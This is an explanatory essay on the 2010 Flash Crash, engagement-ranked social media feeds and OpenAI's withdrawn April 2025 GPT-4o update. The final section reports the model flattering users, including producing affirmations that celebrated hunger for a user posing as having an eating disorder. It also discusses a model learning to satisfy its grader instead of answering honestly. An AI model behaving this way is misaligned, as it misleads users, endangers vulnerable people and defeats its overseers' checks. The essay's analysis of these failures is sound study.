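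Over the previous three days, about 5,900 E-minis had changed hands in an average minute. At that pace, the program would have needed well over two hours to sell 75,000, but it took about twenty minutes. Resale explains only part of the difference, because trading was already heavy on 6 May before the crash. Still, under the program's rule, 27,000 contracts of trading called for about 2,400 further sales, although the fast traders had bought only 200 more contracts than they had sold.

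### Sorting 15,000 accounts by behaviour

The public record of E-mini trades does not identify the traders. The CFTC could obtain a version that identified the account on each side of every trade, and its economists used it to study what each account had done. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. There was no official list of which accounts belonged to fast traders, so they sorted the accounts by behaviour.

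The researchers looked for intermediaries, traders who buy from one person and soon sell to another. An account counted as one if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, ended those days with a net position averaging no more than 5% of its daily volume, and strayed very little from that position during the day. An account that traded 1,000 contracts a day could finish with about 50 more or fewer than it started with. The researchers labelled the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. They classified accounts by their behaviour before the crash so that a firm that acted differently on 6 May would stay in its group and the change would be visible.

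The 16 accounts, about one in a thousand, handled 34% of the volume on the three ordinary days and 29% on the day of the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the low point, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. Both groups' holdings were far too small to absorb the difference, and most of those contracts went to traders who were probably selling shares at the same time.

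The researchers then compared, second by second, how the fast traders' holdings moved with the price. On ordinary days, these traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, the reverse of what a traditional market maker does. They were also quick to take the last waiting orders before a price changed. They made 34% of the sales that filled a waiting offer to buy, but 55% of those just before the price dropped. The researchers found no significant change in how the fast traders' holdings moved with the price when the market fell on 6 May, but the market makers' pattern did change.

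The fast traders do not seem to have started the crash. They behaved as usual during it, but their usual behaviour included selling into a falling market. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that holdings caused price changes or the reverse. They also tested two dozen coefficients over a fall that lasted only about 800 seconds, so they could have missed a modest change in behaviour. Berman reported a similar pattern in the stock market. A group of 17 fast-trading firms became net sellers along with everyone else, and "HFTs did ride that wave down as prices declined", but they had not started the fall.

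### The seller and the spoofer

CME rejected the suggestion that its customer's order had caused the crash. In a statement the day after the joint report came out, it called the order a legitimate hedge and pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising again.

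These figures are evidence against the idea that one big order simply pushed the price down. They are weaker evidence against the regulators' account, in which the order changed how others traded, with a delay of several minutes. A share below 9% is also expected when volume is climbing quickly, because the program based its selling on the previous minute's volume. But CME had reason to object to an explanation centred on one seller. Research by Menkveld and Yueshen, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, suggests that the trading that normally keeps the E-mini in line with a fund tracking the same index may have broken down during the crash. That would have cut the seller off from many of the buyers it was counting on.

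In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, the crime of placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. His program placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that hardly anyone could accept them. Other traders saw what looked like many sellers and lowered their own prices. According to the US complaint, his orders on 6 May at times made up more than a fifth of the E-minis on offer, and his program changed them more than 19,000 times.

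Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He admitted deceiving the market over about five years and agreed to give up $12.8 million in profits. Neither offence required prosecutors to show that he had caused the crash. Prosecutors later asked for leniency because he had helped with other cases, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

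The CFTC's head of enforcement had said in 2015 that Sarao was significantly responsible for an imbalance of orders, which was one of the conditions that led to the crash. Economists have mostly given him a smaller role or none. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), studied the exchange's detailed order data and thought it highly unlikely that his spoofing had caused the crash. In their simulations, a large sell order in a nervous market could cause a crash without any spoofing. Sarao had also withdrawn his orders by about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and had used the same trick on many other days without a crash. He may still have deterred some buyers earlier in the afternoon, but that effect would be hard to measure precisely.

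The 2010 report did not mention him, which is more troubling than his contribution to the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues used data that contained only completed trades, and a spoofer intends to cancel his misleading orders before they trade. Regulators had the full list of orders, but they were trying to find out why the buyers had vanished, not looking for an account that kept cancelling its sell orders. A private trader in Chicago noticed the pattern while replaying the day's orders and reported it to the CFTC in 2012.

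Probably no one was to blame for the crash as a whole, even though someone was to blame for the spoofing. Somebody at the fund manager chose a program with no limit on price or speed, and trading firms posted offers of one cent. These choices mattered, but each person had reason to think their own was harmless, and on most afternoons it would have been. In Perrow's terms, the markets were complex and tightly coupled, and the crash was over before anyone could have worked out what was happening.

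### Halting trades without a diagnosis

CME's computers triggered the five-second pause without anyone needing to know about the fund manager, the fast traders or Sarao. They checked whether the next chain of automatic sales would move the price by more than six index points, about half a per cent, and if so, they stopped matching orders. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. The pause gave buyers time to appear and firms a chance to check that the prices on their screens were real.

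No such safeguard covered individual shares across all the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of its stocks that afternoon, but orders could go elsewhere. Firms also had their own pauses, which started at different times. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so that many people can't see. Within weeks, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused a stock on every exchange if its price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013, the exchanges began replacing it with a system of price limits, which the SEC made permanent in 2019. For most large companies, trades must now stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If a stock stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Separate rules halt the whole stock market after a fall of 7%, and did so four times in March 2020.

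Halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 of them, many on funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders struggled to value the funds because they could not trade some of the shares they held. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities dropped the rule after four trading days. Halts seem to work best when they are short and people have no reason to rush to trade before they begin. Even then, Berman warned, price limits treat "only the symptom".

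### An audit trail for the stock market

To find the cause, investigators had to combine trading records. The CFTC assembled its E-mini data within a few weeks because all the trades took place on one exchange. The SEC needed a dedicated team and about three months to do the same for shares, which traded on many venues whose records used different formats and clocks. Experts told the team that it could not reconstruct events to the millisecond, so it mostly worked minute by minute. Investigators who reconstruct AI agents' actions from logs have a similar task.

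The SEC responded with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks each order for US shares and options from the customer through every change, transfer, trade or cancellation. Berman thought that with such a database he could have given his speech months earlier. But the SEC adopted the rule requiring it only in July 2012, according to an SEC order, and approved the plan for building it in November 2016. Brokers began reporting in 2020. The database would show a spoofer's cancelled orders for shares, but it does not cover futures, so it would not contain the E-mini orders of Waddell & Reed or Sarao.

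The audit trail has also cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the 2025 budget was over $248 million, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026). Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* puts the cost of building it at more than $500 million. The exchanges ran the system and wanted brokers to pay much of the bill. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and a trade group took the SEC to court over this. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the funding plan, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. Under a two-year replacement described in *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third.

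The other dispute is about privacy, because a database that lets investigators trace any trade to a customer could also be useful to a thief. In July 2026, after an inquiry into leaked SEC case files, the American Securities Association, an industry group, renewed its call to remove small investors' identifying details from the database, as Randall (2026) reports in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor identifiers*. The group has a fair point about the risk, but a spoofer would be much harder to find if the audit trail couldn't link the same person's orders across several brokers.

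The operators cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million. In March 2026, the SEC allowed them to delete data older than three years and relaxed their processing deadlines, according to regalert.today's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). In November, the SEC proposed to take over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for it. Congress would fund it, and exchanges and brokers would keep reporting largely the same data. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

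Public funding would end the dispute over who pays, but it would leave the database dependent on annual funding from Congress. The three-year limit may matter more to investigators. The CFTC heard about Sarao's orders two years after the crash, and prosecutors charged him almost three years after that. If a similar tip about shares came more than three years after the trades, the records might already be gone.

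## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social media feed is the stream of posts a person sees when they open an app such as Facebook, X or TikTok. Twitter (now X) and Instagram originally showed the newest posts first. Most large platforms now rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or linger over each one. No editor chooses the order, and every user gets a different one. After the Flash Crash, the CFTC could obtain a record of every E-mini trade, but for most of the history of ranked feeds, outsiders had no right to similar data. Most of what they know comes from leaked documents, experiments that a platform agreed to, and tests that researchers ran without permission.

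### From predictions to a score

Facebook engineers Lada, Wang and Yan describe how the feed is ranked in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021). When a user opens the app, more than a thousand posts are candidates for the feed. A small model narrows them to about 500. Larger neural networks then predict how likely the user is to take actions such as liking or commenting on each post. The system combines these predictions into one score per post, sorts the posts by score, and finally adjusts the order to avoid, for example, showing several videos in a row.

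In simplified form, the score of post $p$ for user $u$ is

$$\text{score}(u,p) = \sum_k w_k \, P_k(u,p)$$

where $P_k$ is the predicted chance that the user takes action $k$, and the weight $w_k$ is the number of points that the company gives that action. Suppose a like is worth 1 point, an angry reaction 5 and a comment 30. The models predict that a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's dog photo and a 0.5% chance of commenting on it, so the photo scores 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. For a post about immigration, they predict a 3% chance of a like, 4% of an angry reaction and 2% of a comment. It scores 0.03 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.83 and goes above the photo, although the user is far less likely to like it.

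People choose the weights, and the whole list might fit on a page. The predictions come from trained models, which at Facebook draw on more than 10,000 signals, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021). Someone who knows every weight still can't tell which posts will rank highest for two billion people, partly because the people who write posts soon notice what works and write more of it.

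### Five points for an angry face

In 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017, its ranking counted each as five likes. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than a like and suggests a stronger response. Over the next three years, it lowered the weight of the angry face in steps. The table applies each weight to two imaginary posts, using actual reactions instead of predicted ones to keep the arithmetic simple.

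| Period | Points per angry reaction | Post with 1,000 likes | Post with 100 likes and 250 angry reactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 2017 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,350 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1,000 | 475 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

The emoji weights were part of a larger effort to stop a decline in posting and commenting. In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour contact with friends and family over passive watching, which research had linked to lower well-being. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, published the point values from internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text five,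 and a substantial comment or reshare thirty. Multipliers then adjusted the points for how close the two people were. To help set these values, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, according to the television station KVIA, and found that they cared more about whom they were dealing with than about the type of interaction.

The change did some of what Facebook wanted. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and comments declined more slowly. But long arguments between strangers also produce many comments. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people fighting about race, while BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal posts did poorly. He said his staff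 felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had his own reasons to complain, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, but Facebook's data scientists were finding the same problem. They wrote that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

Political parties adapted too. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one party's social media team in Poland said its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain told them that harsh attacks got the most engagement, and "you use what works". These were the parties' own accounts, with no comparison group, and parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their tone. Still, parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

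Merrill and Oremus describe how the angry reaction in particular became a problem. The ranking treated it as a sign of interest, so users who clicked it to show dislike, as Zuckerberg once encouraged them to do, would get more posts of the same kind. In 2020 people clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks would have been worth only about 3% as much as the likes. They mattered because they were concentrated on certain posts, and in 2019 the company's data scientists found them "much more frequent" on political misinformation, abuse and false health claims.

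The scoring system also weakened one of Facebook's safeguards. Facebook reduced the reach of posts it judged harmful by halving their scores, which works well enough for an average post with a few hundred points. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion points, enough to stay at the top of a feed even after being halved.

In 2019, staff proposed weighting each emotion separately, but managers refused because they preferred not to judge between emotions. Some employees had pointed out that anger also drives protests against corrupt governments. In April 2020, a team proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Facebook had already removed it for political and health information, where early tests had reduced false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not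 launch it if it reduced engagement much, according to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote. When the company set the weight of the angry reaction to zero that September, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before.

Nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted an angrier platform, so the problem began unintentionally, because engagement was a poor proxy. That explanation fits less well by 2019, when the company's own researchers had described the harm and managers had turned down some of the remedies. Facebook's spokesman replied that political divisions in America had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true, but it doesn't address the narrower finding that the ranking weights changed what people saw and what parties posted. It is much harder to establish whether the feeds changed people's politics,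 and leaked memos are not enough to do so.

### Test accounts and published code

An outsider can test a feed with automated accounts, often called sock puppets. A researcher writes a program that opens an account, watches or follows certain things, and records what the platform recommends. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal ran more than a hundred such accounts on TikTok. One of them lingered on sad videos and skipped most others. After about 36 minutes, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression. The account never liked or followed anything, which showed that viewing time alone could steer the feed. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than an account programmed this way.

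Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues used the method on a larger scale in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Nature, 2026). They created accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia, had each watch mostly Democratic or mostly Republican videos, then recorded the recommendations. An early version of the study covered 323 experiments. The Republican accounts received about 11.8% more videos that matched their side than the Democratic accounts did. Since the researchers controlled everything the accounts did, differences in users' behaviour can't explain the gap. Differences in the supply of videos might explain it, and the researchers could check this only against public counts such as likes and views.

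Test accounts also can't show what people would have watched anyway. Early studies suggested that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme channels. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reviews later work, which found that viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave programs the viewing histories of real YouTube users, then had some of the programs follow the recommendations. On average, those programs ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real users went on to choose.

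Published code has shown outsiders only part of how a feed is ranked. Twitter released much of its ranking code in March 2023 and soon added the weights for ten kinds of engagement. A like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. But the company did not publish the trained model's parameters or the data it had learned from. Outsiders could see how the system combined its predictions of engagement but couldn't compute those predictions, so they couldn't work out which of two posts a given user would see first. In January 2026, X published the code of a new system that replaced most hand-written rules with a model based on its chatbot Grok. That first release left out even the values of the weights.

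### The 2020 election experiments

A platform can run experiments that outsiders can't, because it controls the real feed. Before the 2020 US election, Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to run one with a group of academics. In the experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), about 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users either kept their normal feed or switched to one that showed the newest posts first. It ran from late September to late December.

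People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer posts with insults or slurs. Their political views, knowledge of the news and feelings about the other party did not detectably change. In a companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Facebook showed 23,377 users about a third less content from sources that shared their politics, again with no measurable effect on attitudes. A third experiment removed reshared posts. This cut political news in the feed by more than half but did not significantly change polarization, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

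These are the largest experiments on the subject, and they are strong evidence against the idea that switching off the ranking would quickly calm people down. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of ranking. The Facebook study could reliably detect changes in hostility toward the other party only if they were at least about 0.03 standard deviations. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro estimate that this hostility rose by about 1.1 standard deviations in the United States between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.03 a year. The study could therefore have missed an effect slightly smaller than an average year's rise. But the rise began long before Facebook, and an earlier study by the same economists found that from 1996 to 2012 it was largest among the groups least likely to use the internet.

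The null result may also reflect effects that cancelled out. The chronological feed removed insults but added politics and unreliable news, and the experiment measured only their combined effect. It also could not measure what happens when a whole country changes feeds. The participants' friends kept the ranked feed and went on sharing what it had shown them, as Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Changing the order of posts for a few thousand Americans would also give political parties, such as those in Poland, no reason to rewrite theirs.

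Researchers also disagree about what the ranked feed was during the study. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes, many meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, although they warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used separate Facebook data on views of news links and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

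This matters because Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the entire 24% drop and didn't affect the chronological feed, then without them the ranked feed would have had $0.591 / 0.76 \approx 0.78$ times as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed, or 22% less. Roughly half of the ranked feed's advantage would disappear. The real figure could be quite different because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the dates don't match exactly. The criticism weakens the polarization finding less, since Bagchi and colleagues only suggest that a repeat might come out differently.

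Their more general complaint is hard to answer. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but a platform doesn't have to register changes to its ranking, so it could improve its feed while researchers were watching and change it back later. There is no evidence that Meta made the emergency changes for this reason. The academics' independence was also limited. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, a professor appointed to observe the project, called the studies rigorous but said that "Meta set the agenda".

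### Comparing two feeds without the company

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's ranked feed without needing the company's cooperation. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their feed. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. The participants then rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

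Posts in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. Among political posts alone, the gap in anger was 0.75. People also felt slightly worse about the other side after reading the ranked posts. They said they wanted to see the ranked posts slightly more overall, but they wanted the ranked political posts less than the political posts in the chronological feed. The result for political posts is the most useful because it counters the reply a platform can always make, that people get what they want.

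The researchers also tried reordering each person's feed by what that person said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but mostly because posts from the other side disappeared. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want is a better proxy than counting their clicks, but people often want to hear their own side.

The comparison covers only the first ten posts at one moment, and people judged them one at a time, which is not how people normally scroll. It measures the ranking's effect relative to a chronological feed but can't show whether that effect lasts. The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either, because years of ranked posts have influenced which accounts people follow.

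### Reordering posts in the browser

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed the feed themselves. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The extension then showed the posts in a new order, after a delay of about three seconds. *Science* published the study in 2025.

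The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 and ended with 1,256 participants. The extension pushed hostile posts far down one group's feed for a week and added more of them to another's. Each group had a control group with an unchanged feed. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up about 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate a shift of this size with roughly three years of change in American attitudes. Most participants noticed no change in their feed, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

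Unlike Guess and colleagues, Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of content, which may be why they found an effect. The evidence is limited, though. The uncertainty range for the first group was 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the effect could be close to zero, and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. Participants used X on a computer and had feeds with at least 5% political content. The extension could only rearrange the posts X had sent, so to add hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds.

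Engagement did not change significantly in either group. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, which complicates the common claim that platforms profit from hatred in particular. But political posts got more engagement than other posts, so a ranking that favours politics will also promote hostile posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used the same approach to compare five alternative rankings on 9,386 people recruited in 2024, and also reports lower polarization without a loss of engagement.

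### Switching X's ranking on and off

All the participants in the Meta study had used ranked feeds before it began, so it could test only the effect of turning ranking off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of turning it on. The researchers could do this without the company's involvement because X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks. Some had previously used the chronological feed, and others the ranked one.

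People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more and shifted toward conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and people who saw it began to follow conservative activists. They still followed those accounts after switching the ranking off, so the activists' posts appeared in their chronological feed.

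If the same thing happens on other platforms, the Meta study's null result is much less reassuring, because earlier ranking had already shaped the participants' lists of friends and pages. But the people who moved to the ranked feed had been using the chronological one by choice, so they may react differently from the average user. X in 2023 also differed from Facebook in 2020. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility toward the other party, so the X study found a shift in opinions but not the polarization that most critics of feeds worry about.

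Timing may matter as well. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed using records of who retweeted whom. In about a third of the simulated months, the chronological feed raised engagement instead of lowering it, so a seven-week experiment could easily fall in an unusual period.

### What European law requires

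The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders rights that researchers in the United States lack. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections, public health and children, and consider how their recommendation systems contribute. They must do this again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also take reasonable steps against the risks they find and offer users at least one feed that does not rely on profiling them.

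Each company must also pay an independent firm to audit its compliance every year and must publish the report, though it may remove confidential parts. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Auditors have a right to the company's data and premises, far more access than Milli or Piccardi had. But because each company chooses and pays its auditor, it may not choose the strictest one. Checking whether a risk assessment follows the rules also doesn't measure how a feed affects people.

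The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also demand access to an algorithm and explanations of it. In January 2025, it asked X for internal documents about its recommendation system, and a year later it extended its investigation to X's move to a system based on Grok. In February 2026, it provisionally found that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback and highly personalised recommendations broke the law because the company had not properly assessed their addictive effects. A company can reply to a provisional finding before the Commission decides on a penalty.

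In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate database of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data that was already public. X challenged the decision in court. Two months before the fine, the Commission had provisionally accused Meta and TikTok of creating similar obstacles for researchers.

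Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for non-public data. They have to show a national regulator that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and need it to study systemic risks in the EU. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data, although it can ask for changes to the request to protect security or trade secrets. Bagchi and colleagues could apply to find out when a platform changed its ranking and by how much. Researchers can also request the results of tests a company has already run, such as the one in which Facebook gave the angry reaction zero weight, but they cannot make the company run new tests.

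## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. By 28 April, the company was withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and endorsed almost anything they wrote, a behavior AI researchers call sycophancy. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this, but the company had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Like comments and reactions on Facebook, these ratings were a proxy for whether the product served people well.

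Almost everything the public knows about the training comes from OpenAI. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that explanation "relatively thin". He was much happier with OpenAI's longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reminded him of the reports engineers write after an outage. Neither account gives the size of the changes or the test scores, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

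### Training a model on rewards

OpenAI starts each update from a base model that has learned to predict text. It trains that model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model writes answers to a prompt, graders score each answer, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, or reward, combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, and someone has to decide how much each signal counts.

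As an illustration, take just two signals, quality and user approval, each scored from 0 to 1. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.80 for quality and 0.55 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.75 and 0.80. If approval carries a share $w$ of the weight and quality carries the rest, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.80(1-w) + 0.55w = 0.80 - 0.25w$$

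$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.75(1-w) + 0.80w = 0.75 + 0.05w$$

The two answers score the same when $0.30w = 0.05$, so the honest answer scores higher when approval carries less than one sixth of the weight and lower when it carries more. The quality grader rates the honest answer higher whatever the weight.

The April update combined several changes, including more use of user feedback, adjustments to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI tests many such changes separately before combining them. Its early assessment was that each had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

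The same two answers show how changes that pass on their own can fail when combined. Suppose approval starts with 10% of the weight, and one team raises it to 15%. Another team gives the model a memory, which lets it tailor its praise and increases the flattering answer's approval from 0.80 to 0.90.

| Change | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.7750 | 0.7550 |
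| More weight on approval | 0.7625 | 0.7575 |
| Memory | 0.7750 | 0.7650 |
| Both | 0.7625 | 0.7725 |

With both changes, the flattering answer leads by only 0.01, but training applies that advantage repeatedly. In a simplified version of the process, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by $e^{k\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is that answer's lead in reward and $k$ grows with the amount of training. If $k$ is 400, a model that starts out flattering 10% of the time ends up flattering 1.5% of the time with the extra weight alone, 0.2% with memory alone and 86% with both. Real training has more signals, and developers usually limit how far a model can move from its starting point, so the change would be less abrupt.

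### Why the checks didn't stop it

Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model through fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Safety tests mostly check whether the model helps malicious users, and how it answers questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new model, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of everyone else. Finally, experienced staff talk to the model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check".

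For the April update, the fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly asked them to look for. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The company was also researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that research part of the release process.

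The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it counted thumbs-ups, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. In the worked example, replacing honest answers with flattering ones raises approval from 0.55 to 0.80, which such a test would record as an improvement. Adding more users would only have made the wrong result more certain, whereas more testing can help find a rare failure that testers would recognise when they saw it.

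OpenAI then released the model because the measurements were good, despite the testers' unease. It later called this "the wrong call". A company that stopped for every vague misgiving would release very little, so the decision was harder than it looks now. But the testers' job was to notice what the measurements missed, and managers couldn't tell from those measurements whether the testers were right.

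### Four days in public

Users soon noticed that the model agreed with them even when they would normally expect pushback, as MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes, and they shared examples online, some of them funny. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a more serious one from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". A safety test aimed at malicious users would probably not include this request, because it endangers only the person asking.

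By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This reduced the flattery quickly because it required no retraining. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid destabilising the service.

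Facebook took years to reduce the weight of its angry reaction to zero. ChatGPT's fault was much easier to see, because a single answer could reveal it and anyone could post a screenshot. A Facebook user couldn't see the feed that different weights would have produced. OpenAI could also restore an earlier model, while Facebook could not easily undo the habits its ranking had encouraged in publishers and political parties.

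The wider problem continued after the withdrawal. In June 2025, the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill described people whose long conversations with ChatGPT had fed delusions. Her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the company's response. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users objected that it brought the old model back for paying customers. Many people sincerely liked GPT-4o's warmth, so a company can't simply treat their approval as a measurement error.

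After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for stopping a release even when the A/B results looked good. The new tests will help catch sycophancy in later updates. OpenAI's willingness to stop a release on a tester's judgement matters more for faults that nobody has listed yet, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether the company keeps that promise under commercial pressure.

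### Learning what the grader wants

Training on approval could teach a model a habit of praising people, or it could teach the model to work out what its grader rewards and supply that. The two can't be told apart while the grader rewards flattery. If the company then corrects the grader, further training should weaken the habit. A model that had learned to satisfy its grader would also improve, but only where it inferred that its honesty was being graded. OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that GPT-4o had learned to work out what its grader rewarded.

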